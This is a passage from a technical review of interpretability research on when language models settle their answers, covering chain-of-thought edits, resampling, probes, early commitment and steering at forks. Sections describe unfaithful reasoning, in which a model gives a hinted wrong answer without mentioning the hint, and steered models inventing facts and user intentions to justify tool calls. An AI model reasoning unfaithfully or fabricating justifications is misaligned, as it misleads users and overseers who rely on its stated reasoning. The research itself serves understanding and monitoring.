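Off-policy edits can also fail because the model corrects them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited chains from nine models at five fixed points, from 10% to 90% of their length. The edits included false facts, wrong steps and unrelated Wikipedia text. In most cases, at least five of eight rollouts still reached the correct answer. Expressions of doubt, normally found in about 15% of sentences, became more common right after an edit and returned to normal within about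 five sentences.

However, the researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, so correct answers were probably very likely before the edits. The models may therefore have recovered partly because the outcome was nearly settled and partly because they can correct mistakes. The edit that most consistently reduced accuracy was a paraphrase of the chain up to that point, which kept the meaning but removed many expressions of doubt. This makes a paraphrase by another model a poor neutral control. A better control would be a sentence sampled from the model itself that has the same meaning as the original.

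The same edit can have different effects at different positions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts a fixed sentence at 240 points in an agent's reasoning. The sentence claims that the agent's second-choice action is correct, and the model then has to choose an action immediately, with no opportunity to correct the edit. The sentence had less effect when the model was already more confident in its action, with a rank correlation of −0.42. Confidence also tended to be higher later in the reasoning, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of confidence from the effect of position.

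A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the outcome may already have been settled at that position or the edit may have been too unnatural for its effect to last. An on-policy edit with the same intended meaning helps distinguish these explanations, particularly if similar edits change the outcome elsewhere in the response. Token-level forking analysis partly avoids the problem because it only considers replacements that the model was reasonably likely to sample.

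### Hints that work gradually

Some influences are spread across many positions. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 problems on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each problem, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the first sentence of its chain of thought to a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, generating 100 rollouts each time.

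The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the rollouts included more sentences. Macar and colleagues describe this in their conference slides as having "no single pivot point". Most of the individual curves they plot also rise gradually, which matters because an average over 40 problems could look gradual even if every response had one sharp jump at a different place. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in responses to prompts with the hint.

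*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an unreviewed blog post, re-examines the data and finds some repeated questions. On 28 distinct questions, the hinted answer's share rises from 30% with none of the chain to 99% with all of it. A share near 100% is expected at the end, because the chain has usually reached that answer by then. The same chains raise the share from 29% to 93% in a smaller DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in a small Qwen model. Text from another source can therefore have a large effect when it is a long, coherent argument rather than one inserted sentence.

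These gradual curves don't show that ordinary decisions are equally gradual. Under the averaging rule, an answer's probability can't predictably rise as a model continues its own text. Here the model wrote the chain with the hint, but the rollouts came from a prompt without it, so every sentence could raise the answer's probability slightly. A steady rise from 30% to 99% over 30 sentences takes only 2.3 points per sentence. In a chain sampled without the hint, an outcome that starts at 30% would move up or down by about 8 points per sentence if the expected movement were spread evenly.

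The curves show how tests at single positions can miss an influence. Moving the whole passage shows that the sentences in a hinted chain can together almost completely determine the answer, yet replacing any one of them might change it by only a few points. A researcher who only replaced single sentences could conclude that the text barely matters.

### Thresholds and cost

All these measures depend on deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.8 because that was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences. About half of the replacements therefore count as different, no matter how much they vary. Similarity scores can also miss small but decisive changes. "The answer is 19 bits" and "The answer is 20 bits" may have almost identical embeddings, so the filter could discard a replacement that changes the outcome.

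Resilience may also be overestimated for content near the start of a response, because it uses the closest match anywhere in the continuation. More text follows early content, so the search has more chances to find a sentence above the threshold. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when few replacements pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten. They also note that their method doesn't fully handle answers the model can reach by several independent routes. Removing one route may then change nothing, even if the model normally uses it.

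Resampling sentences takes less compute than scanning every token, but still a lot. With 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences, and an average of half the chain left to write, a 4,208-token response requires generating about 30 million tokens. Running 100 rollouts at every token would require almost 900 million. Macar and colleagues consider their approach better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs, and suggest concentrating the rollouts on selected positions.

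Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how the predictions for later sentences changed. This doesn't require new rollouts, but its results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (about 0.20 on average). In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead delete sentences and recalculate the probability of the text that follows. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. But the later text stays fixed, even where it repeats the deleted content, so the method measures how strongly the existing response relies on a sentence, not what the model would have written without it.

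## Decisions that form before the text shows them

Resampling shows where a different token or sentence would have changed the outcome, but not what the network had already computed by then. The network's activations may have favoured one outcome long before the token that seems to decide it, so an intervention at that token could come too late. Several studies from 2026 report such early decisions, while Shkolnikov argues that some supposed hidden choices can't have existed.

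### How long before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues measured how early a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, favours the verdict it goes on to write. In their main task, the model has to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It fills in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token $t$ before the verdict, they compute

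$$\delta_t = \ln P_t(\text{yes}) - \ln P_t(\text{no})$$

where $P_t(\text{yes})$ is the probability of a continuation that states the verdict "yes" straight away. A $\delta$ of 0 means an even split, and 2 means about 88% for "yes".

The model commits once its eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 and stays ahead until the answer onset, where the verdict becomes readable. The *lead* is the number of tokens between the commitment and the answer onset.

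| Question | Responses | Mean answer onset | Mean lead | Mean lead with a margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | token 43 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| The same, with a reworded template | 96 | token 54 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | token 41 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 64 | token 37 | 31.1 | 20.8 |

By definition, the lead is at least one token if the model clearly favours its eventual answer once it has written "Verdict:". The template explains more of the lead. By a rough count, ten tokens separate the last digit of the total from the verdict, and the median lead in the main task is also ten. So in a typical response, the preference probably settles when the model finishes the addition, which is also when a reader could work out the answer. Before that, the preference switches between answers about four times.

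The comparison task is a better example of an early decision. The preference settles about five tokens into the response, probably before the model has written out either sum. The model could roughly compare the two sums from the prompt alone, though not always correctly, and 16% of the answers were wrong. In eight of the wrong responses, the model had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before writing it. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

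Three other small models showed the same pattern, and a stricter version of the experiment gave shorter but still positive leads. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the preference stabilises early. They stress that the preference depends on how the verdicts are worded, that researchers can identify the commitment time only afterwards, and that text written after that time may still matter. When they steered the model towards the other verdict, $\delta$ moved by an average of 0.12 at the highest strength, compared with a typical margin of 2.6. No final answer changed in their small test of generated responses.

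### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

Some models can call tools, such as a search function, and must decide for each request whether to use one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict this choice before the model starts to reason. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, on two reasoning models and two benchmarks.

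Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random request that led to a tool call above a random one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they recovered by the end. In over 80% of cases, the probes made the same prediction before the reasoning as at its end.

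These probes predict choices across different prompts. Many requests in the benchmarks come without a suitable tool, so an activation that encodes whether a tool fits will predict most of the choices. Repeated runs of one prompt all start from the same activation, so the probe makes the same prediction for every run, even if the runs end differently.

Suppose a model calls a tool in 90% of runs for half of the prompts and in 10% of runs for the other half. A probe that separates the two groups perfectly, but gives the same score to every prompt within a group, predicts tool calls with an AUROC of 0.90. It ranks a run with a call above a run without one 81% of the time and ties them 18% of the time, and ties count half. But one run in ten goes against its prompt's usual outcome, so a probe can have a high AUROC before the reasoning starts even if some choices are made later.

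To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues turned it into a steering vector, the difference between the average activations for requests with and without a tool call. At the highest strength, the vector changed the model's choice in these shares of 100 requests:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
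| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect isn't general damage to the model.

When steering changed the model's choice, its reasoning often justified the new one. One user asked the model to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned that the volume function must be the right one and set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, default values or user intentions. When steering suppressed calls, most of the cases on which the judges agreed involved longer hesitation instead.

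This steering result is weaker evidence that the choice came before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from the last position before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so it could have acted during the reasoning or at the tool call itself. The same steering induced calls in only 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases with reasoning off, compared with 62% with reasoning on. If the prompt had already settled the choice and the reasoning only justified it, steering should have worked about equally well in both modes.

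The steering may work through the invented reasons, with the vector making an unfounded claim more likely and the claim then leading the model to call the tool. Pasting the steered reasoning into an unsteered run would test this. If the model still called the tool, the text alone would be enough to explain the call.

### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A probe can succeed even if no later computation uses the information it finds. *Where's the Plan?* uses rhyming couplets to distinguish information that a probe can find from information that the model uses later. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. The probes did far better than on ordinary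 text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses from word frequency. The signal at the line break grew with model size in all three families they tested, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

They then patched the activation at the line break. In one test, they replaced it with the activation from a first line that ended in "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Across such pairs, the patch redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's couplets (95% interval 48% to 78%). In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word of the first line usually changed the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect shifted from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break.

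The line break can attend to the word before it, so its activation may contain the rhyme as a by-product. When the model later produces a rhyming word, it can attend to "fright" directly, without using the copy at the line break. A researcher who relied on the probe would intervene at the line break and see no effect in most of these models.

The patching results come from only five pairs of first lines, and Gemma-3-27B's rate varied between 40% and 90% across pairs. The older Gemma 2 9B also uses the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026), a separate study, found that steering there can change that model's rhyme.

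A model can also settle on a rhyme without planning the rest of the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers amplified the internal features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger Qwen3 models switched to that rhyme, but there was little sign that they chose the words in between to lead up to it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-2B followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but researchers found no evidence that it had planned "habit" in advance. Even when the rhyme sound is settled early, the exact word may remain open until shortly before the model writes it. A researcher who defines the outcome as the sound may therefore count it as decided earlier than one who defines it as the word.

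### Asking for the answer early

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracks choices through much longer reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moves through a 9-by-9 grid written as text to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each of 1,276 moves, the researchers cut the reasoning at up to 80 points, appended a fixed suffix that forces an immediate choice, and compared the probabilities of left, right, up and down. They define commitment as the earliest of these points after which the most probable action no longer changes.

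The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 cases where the text stated a clear conclusion, the forced choice settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. The average probability of the eventual action rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. But the top-ranked action changed six times on average before it settled. Only 37% of the moves were settled before the reasoning first considered an action by name, so most were still undecided when the visible deliberation began.

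This definition always produces a commitment point, because every series of choices has a last change. As a rough baseline, if the six changes were spread evenly over the average of 77 measured points, about 11% of the reasoning would typically remain after the last change. The measured figure is 51%, so the preference does become more stable, though it may be less stable than the study suggests. After the eventual action reached a probability above 0.9, the top choice changed again in 8.9% of cases. That figure excludes cases where a different action had a probability above 0.9 and was later replaced.

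A more basic problem is that forcing an answer can create the preference it is meant to measure. Without the suffix, a model in the middle of its reasoning might continue describing the grid and give all four actions almost no probability as the next token. The suffix requires an action, and the researchers rescale the four probabilities to sum to one. One action therefore always ranks highest, even if the model had no preference before.

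The results before any reasoning suggest such a bias. For moves that ended in "right", the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66. For moves that ended in "up" or "down", it gave the eventual action an average of only 0.14. A model that tends to answer "right" when made to answer early will seem to commit early whenever "right" is also its final choice. Moves to the right had the earliest median commitment, 39% of the way through, compared with 61% for moves down.

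*Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that the suffix also gives the model more computation, since the network runs a few more times before it produces a forced answer and can use those steps to combine information from the text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that a request for only the answer may also elicit different processing from a request to reason. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reduces one of these problems by allowing for a stage in which the model has no guess. Nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's responses to a set of mathematics problems started in that stage, and many went directly to their final answer.

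A forced answer can also differ from the model's most common answer after free reasoning. On the forecasting questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the two matched only 67% of the time. In the example about 91, the immediate verdict was more certain than the rollouts.

Conversely, an outcome can be nearly certain before the model can state it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after the first step of school-level word problems. The models could already give the right answer in fewer than 5% of the responses that eventually reached it. But if a model solves a problem in 95% of rollouts, success is nearly certain from the start, even though the model can't state the answer until it has done the arithmetic. The same is probably true of Zhang and colleagues' main task, where all 96 answers were correct but the preferred verdict kept changing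 until late in the response.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also tests whether the prompt or the reasoning controls the forced choice. The researchers took the prompt for one move and appended part of the reasoning from another move that had ended in a different action. The action from the transplanted reasoning received an average probability of at least 0.60, compared with at most 0.17 for the action that went with the prompt. This held even with only the first tenth of the reasoning, which is odd because when reasoning followed its own prompt, the eventual action averaged only 0.35 at that point. The chosen pairs may have included unusually many moves where the model preferred an action early.

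Changing the activations had much less effect. A probe on the last twelve reasoning tokens before the suffix could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Steering at those tokens produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all twelve activations at the best layer with those from another move produced that move's action in 20.8% of cases. The edits may have missed the right layers or directions, so these results don't prove that the model doesn't use the information. They show again that a position where a probe works well can be a poor place to intervene.

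### Runs that share the same state

Shkolnikov objects that runs with the same prefix can't already contain different choices, as the earlier secret-number game illustrated. Asking the model what it chose doesn't answer this objection, because the question adds new tokens and so creates a new state.

He tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B by showing them ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt named the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. He also sampled a choice from the model and added it to the text, and later answers matched it about 99% of the time. The models could thus retain a choice once the text contained one. An earlier study had interpreted the changing answers they gave to repeated questions without such a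 choice as drifting beliefs.

The argument rules out hidden differences between runs, but not a preference that all the runs share. If a model names option 7 in 90% of runs, the shared state may well have favoured 7, though the wording of the question could also contribute. The argument also applies only while the prefixes are identical. Once two runs of the grid task have sampled different reasoning, their states differ, and they can commit to different moves halfway through.

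### An early lean and a later fork

The evidence for early decisions and the argument against hidden choices are compatible. If the model's internal state favours one outcome early on, rollouts from that point will already reach that outcome more often than others. A fork is a later position where sampling resolves the remaining uncertainty.

For an outcome with two possible values, such as whether the model calls a tool, the two parts can be separated exactly. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of a call given the prompt $x$. Across many prompts and runs,

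$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}[p(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(x)\,(1-p(x))\big]$$

The first term is the variation between prompts, which a probe could in principle predict before the first reasoning token. The second is the variation between runs of the same prompt, which no probe at that position can predict. In the earlier example, with call rates of 90% and 10%, the total is 0.25, with 0.16 between prompts and 0.09 between runs. So 64% of the variation comes from the prompt, and the other 36% arises during sampling. By the identity derived earlier, the squared changes in the probability of a call over one sampled response also add up to 0.09 on average.

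The same reasoning applies later in a response. Suppose the forced choice in the grid task has settled on "left". If 98% of rollouts from that point also end in "left", the outcome is nearly decided, but if only 75% do, an important fork may still follow. The forced choice alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The remaining uncertainty can also disappear gradually, over many sentences that each shift the outcome a little, as happened with the professor's hint.

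Rollouts would also make the tool-calling results easier to interpret. For "play baby Shark", the probe gave a 16% chance of a tool call before the reasoning started. A hundred unsteered rollouts of that prompt would show whether the model makes the call about 16 times. If it does, the steering made the model more likely to do something it already sometimes did. If it never makes the call, the steering produced behaviour that the model wouldn't normally show, and the result reveals less about how it normally decides.

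## Steering at undecided positions compared with steering elsewhere

Steering may work well at a fork, because a small change there might lead to a different outcome. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how open the outcome was at each token of a response and how well steering worked from there. Steering worked better before the fork, though part of that difference would appear even if the vector pushed equally hard at every token.

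### Starting before or after the fork

The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and four reasoning questions on which the model was unsure. Its most common answer to each question appeared in only four to six of ten sampled responses. For each question, they generated a greedy base path and used rollouts to estimate the outcome distribution at every token.

In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75 instead. The cost price is 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. In the base path, the model calculated the cost price correctly, then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and answered with a 3% loss. At the word "loss", token 114, the outcome distribution shifted sharply from the right answer to the wrong one.

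To build a steering vector for an answer, Zur and colleagues sampled 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't, then subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. They kept the token position whose vector best separated the two groups in held-out responses, with about 80% accuracy. For the book question, this was token 200, near the end, where the answer had probably already appeared.

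They then sampled ten continuations from each position of the base path, adding the steering vector at that position and at every new token. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that ended in the target answer, minus the share that would have without steering. For "3% profit", success was fairly high up to token 114 and then fell abruptly to nearly zero. Success also dropped sharply at the change points for the other three questions.

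Ten continuations give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but neighbouring positions give similar results, so noise doesn't explain the drop. The bigger limitation is that steering never stops once it starts, so a run steered from token 50 is also steered at token 114. The experiment therefore compares starting before the fork with starting after it, and can't show whether steering only at the fork would have been enough. Starting earlier also steers more tokens, but starting one token later steers only one fewer, which wouldn't produce a sudden drop.

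Zur and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.57 between steering success and the unsteered probability of the target answer, across the tokens of the book question and with both quantities on a logarithmic scale. The average over the four questions is 0.64. These correlations rest on a few drops in four responses rather than hundreds of independent data points, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and two curves that each drop once at the same place will correlate however many tokens lie on either side. Success after subtraction can also be zero or negative, where the logarithm is undefined, so the researchers must have dropped or adjusted some points.

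They conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain of its answer. But the correlation is with the probability of the target answer, which isn't the same as uncertainty. In the book question, "3% profit" went from a plausible answer to a nearly impossible one, so its probability and the model's uncertainty fell together. A target whose probability rose from 50% to nearly 100% would help distinguish the two, because the model's uncertainty would fall as the probability rose.

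### Equal pushes and unequal effects

A push of fixed size changes a probability most when the outcome is open. The natural unit for this is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a probability of 50%. Raising one token's score by 1 before the softmax adds exactly 1 to that token's log-odds at a temperature of 1, whatever its starting probability. If steering adds $b$ to the log-odds of an outcome, its probability rises from $p$ to $p'$, and

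$$p' - p = \frac{(e^b-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{1+(e^b-1)\,p}$$

With $b = 1$, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but 0.98 rises only to 0.993. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 70 responses with steering and 70 without at the undecided position, but about 1,300 of each at the settled one. With 100 responses per group, the vector would probably appear to work at the undecided position and do nothing at the settled one, even though the push was equally strong at both. A larger effect at an undecided position may therefore reflect the position's sensitivity rather than a better vector.

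The direction and strength of the push matter as well:

| Starting probability of the target | After a push of 1 | After a push of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.9996 |

Weak steering changes an output's probability most when that probability starts near 50%. Strong steering raises it by more percentage points from 12% than from 50%, because a probability that starts at 50% has less room to rise. Even from 2%, the gain is slightly larger than from 50%.

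The drop in the book question could therefore have two explanations. Suppose steering raised the right answer, "3% profit", from 50% to 73% before the fork. The same change in log-odds after the fork would raise it only from 2% to 5%, which ten continuations couldn't distinguish from no effect. If steering had instead raised it from 50% to 98%, the same change in log-odds after the fork would still produce the right answer about half the time. A drop to nearly zero would then mean that steering had a weaker effect on the log-odds after the fork, perhaps because the later layers no longer responded to the vector. Comparing changes in log-odds would help to separate these cases, but it requires far more than ten continuations, because the estimated log-odds are infinite when all ten agree.

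Zur and colleagues' correlation could come from a vector that was equally strong at every token. When $p$ is small, a constant push $b$ produces a gain of roughly $(e^b-1)\,p$, which is a rising straight line on logarithmic axes.

Someone who only wants to change the answer may not need to know the reason, since steering has to start before the fork in both cases, but the reason matters for a claim about how the model works. If the push is equally strong throughout, the vector still influences the model after the fork, but the text leaves less for it to change.

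The arithmetic so far treats the outcome as if steering acted on it directly. At a single token, steering can only change which branch the model takes. If it changes the probability of a token by $\Delta q$, the outcome changes by

$$\Delta p = \Delta q\,(p_w - r)$$

where $p_w$ is the probability of the outcome after that token and $r$ is its average probability after the others. In the example about 91, a push of 1 raises "7" from 60% to 80% and thereby raises "no" from 65% to 80%. The same push at the choice between "so" and "hence" also moves a word from 60% to 80%, but the share of "no" stays at 65%.

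### Predicting the outcome distribution from activations

Since rollouts take so much compute, Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the model's activation there. They used ten random AQuA word problems. At layer 8, the probes' KL divergence loss was 0.11.

Part of that success could come from the text alone, since anyone who reads "Now, we can calculate the loss" can guess where the response is going. To test this, the researchers fed the same text to Google's Gemma-2-2B and trained probes on its activations. These probes reached a loss of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the probes on Llama's activations. Treating all answers as equally likely gave a much higher loss of 1.53. The gap between Llama and Gemma suggests that Llama's activations carry some information about its own later choices beyond what another model extracts from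 the words. It could also partly reflect differences between the models, as Gemma is smaller and may encode arithmetic less well.

The probes were tested on held-out token positions from the same questions they were trained on. Outcome distributions barely change over long stretches, so a probe can do well by identifying which stretch of the response a token belongs to. It also seems that few positions were undecided, because the uniform guess had a mean loss of 1.53. With natural logarithms and AQuA's five answer options, the largest possible loss for that guess is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, reached only when one answer is certain. A mean of 1.53 corresponds to roughly 98% certainty at a typical token, or about 93% if there was a sixth category for other answers. The probes may therefore have been trained on few undecided positions, where an estimate that takes little compute would be most useful.

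### Steering half the tokens at random

Another way to test whether position matters is to fix an *intervention budget*, the share of token positions that a method may steer, and vary how the method chooses them. The simplest way is to choose at random. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each generated token with a fixed probability.

They built their vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They added up the ten features whose activity differed most between, say, fearful and neutral text. The tasks were to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic and to make continuations of neutral prompts fearful or sad. Separate classifiers scored the results.

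In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. The emotion tasks needed about 70% of tokens to reach over 75% of the full effect. For fear in the smaller Gemma-2 2B, half the tokens were nowhere near enough:

| Share of tokens steered in Gemma-2 2B | Drop in toxicity score | Gain in fear score |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
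| 29% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 49% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 71% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 87% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

With half the tokens steered, toxicity reaches 90% of the effect in the last row, but fear reaches only 43%. Much of the fear curve's upward bend may come from the probability scale. One unsteered continuation in the paper has a fear score of 0.018. If unsteered scores are typically about 2%, the five gains are increases of about 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9 in log-odds. These are roughly proportional to the number of steered tokens, which could happen even if no token mattered more than the others.

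Toxicity behaves differently, and a second method in the paper helps to show why. It steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens of randomly chosen responses. Dividing the average effect across all responses by the share that were steered gives the effect on a steered response. Steering the first 32 tokens of a Gemma response lowers its toxicity score by 0.20 to 0.26, which is most of the effect of steering 87% of all tokens, and extending this to 64 tokens adds little. For fear, steering the first 32 tokens has an effect of about 0.1 and steering the first 64 about 0.15, well short of 0.25. The toxicity of a continuation thus seems to depend heavily on its opening, while fear builds up as more of the text is steered.

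Sparse steering in general may also need fewer than half the tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues set the strength for steering every token, then kept it fixed as they steered fewer. In a separate test, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. Steering fewer tokens more strongly can replace steering many weakly, so the number of steered tokens doesn't fully describe how much a method intervenes.

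### The case for high-entropy tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, argue that the budget belongs at positions where the model is uncertain of the next token. Their method doesn't alter activations. It trains a second model to estimate, from an unfinished response, how highly a reward model would rate the finished one, and uses these estimates $V$ to adjust the probabilities of the leading candidates for the next token:

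$$q'_w \propto q_w\, e^{\beta V_w}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the steering strength. Hu and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which tokens to steer, using 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions with each of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The rules selected tokens at random, at the start of the response, by entropy, or by how far back the model's attention reached. A separate reward model consistently gave the highest ratings to responses steered at tokens selected by entropy.

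For this kind of intervention, choosing positions by entropy should work better than choosing them at random, even if the text contains no forks. The formula shifts the log-odds between two candidates by $\beta(V_1 - V_2)$. A shift of 2 raises a candidate's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Most tokens are nearly certain, as Ko and colleagues showed, so random selection mostly picks positions where the method can barely change anything. The comparison is good evidence that steering at those positions has little effect with this method, but not that the response is decided at the remaining ones.

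Steering activations at a near-certain token may leave that token unchanged and still influence the text that follows, because later positions attend to the altered keys and values in the cache. Adjusting a token's probabilities, by contrast, affects later text only if it changes which token is chosen. A rule for where to intervene that suits Hu and colleagues' method might therefore suit steering vectors poorly.

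### Equal budgets, different tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested this with steering vectors. They used the same two models and three targets as in the coin-flip study, and kept the vector, layer and strength constant while varying which tokens they steered. They adjusted each rule for choosing tokens to steer the same share of them, and the actual share stayed within four percentage points of the intended one.

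One of the paper's own rules steers the tokens least aligned with the desired behaviour. It computes the dot product between the current activation and the steering direction and intervenes when the result is low. The second rule also keeps a running average of about the last five tokens, so it steers more when the text has been off target for a while. The alternatives included steering at random tokens, at tokens with high entropy and at tokens where the entropy had just risen.

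When the fewest tokens were steered, the two alignment rules changed behaviour two to three times as much as the random and entropy rules. The differences shrank as more tokens were steered, as they must when nearly every token is included. With about half the tokens steered, the rule with a memory reached 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. It also damaged the text less, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. On general instructions with the toxicity vector, perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 for this rule at half the tokens, 28.1 for the entropy rule and 41.2 for steering every token.

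This contradicts the claim that uncertain positions are in general the right ones to steer. The experiment used only Hu and colleagues' selection rule, without the learned estimates and the search over several candidate responses that their full system also includes, so it doesn't refute that system.

The entropy rule also acted one token late, which matters at forks. Steering acts in a middle layer, before the network has computed the probabilities of the next token, so the rule has to use the entropy from the previous step, when the model chose the token before. In the example about 91, the entropy is high after "Dividing by", but the rule would trigger steering only once "7" or "5" was in the text, which may be too late. Running the network once to get the entropy, and again with steering where the entropy is high, would remove the delay but require some extra computation.

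The low sampling temperature of 0.1 makes this delay more important. At that temperature, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes 98/2. Raising the score of the less likely token by 1 almost completely reverses those odds, while the same increase does nothing to a 95/5 choice. Positions where two tokens have similar probabilities should therefore be especially good places to steer, provided the steering takes effect in time.

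The alignment rules have a further problem, caused by a safeguard that Eshraghi and colleagues applied to every steered token. After adding the vector, they limit the activation's component along the feature direction to between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, steering subtracts 35. A token with a toxic component of 20 would go to −15, so the limit sets it to 0. A token with a component of 2 also ends at 0, so it changes by only 2, compared with 20 for the first token. Taken literally, the procedure even raises negative components to 0, which moves those tokens towards toxicity.

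So the nominal strength is the same, but the actual change is largest at the tokens that the alignment rules select. For toxicity, some of the alignment rules' advantage comes from how the intervention works, and some of the damage that other rules do to the text may have the same cause. The alignment rules also did better for emotions in Llama, but this explanation works less well there because steering adds only 2.5 or 3 and will rarely reach the upper limit.

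The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In a separate toxicity test with Gemma and half the tokens steered, the rule with a memory lowered the score by 0.24, and a random rule lowered it by 0.12. But in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, random steering had lowered it by 0.24 with the same model, task, strength and budget. The newer test used shorter responses and a vector built from more toxic examples, and either difference might have weakened the random baseline.

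### One answer or many words

None of the budget studies estimated outcome distributions, so they don't show whether the tokens they steered were forks. Their targets, such as fear, may also have few forks, because a classifier can detect fear in almost any sentence of a continuation, and a text that starts calmly can still turn fearful at the end. The answer to the book question, by contrast, was nearly settled once the model wrote "loss".

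Suppose, as an extreme case, that a single token decides the outcome and steering works only there. Steering a random 10% of tokens then includes that token in one response out of ten on average, so a rule that always finds it has ten times the effect while steering only one token. Steering a random half of the tokens achieves half the full effect.

Now suppose four tokens are suitable and steering any one of them is enough. Steering a random half of the tokens then gives $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, of the full effect. The toxicity results look more like this second case, in which finding the best position helps little unless very few tokens can be steered. We can't use them to predict how well random steering would work on a question with one correct answer.

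Toxicity could still have its own forks, as its dependence on the first 32 tokens suggests. For example, a response that opens by repeating an insult may be on a different branch from one that changes the subject. Researchers could test this by sampling rollouts from each token of a few such responses and running the toxicity classifier on the finished texts.

### Scoring a whole response

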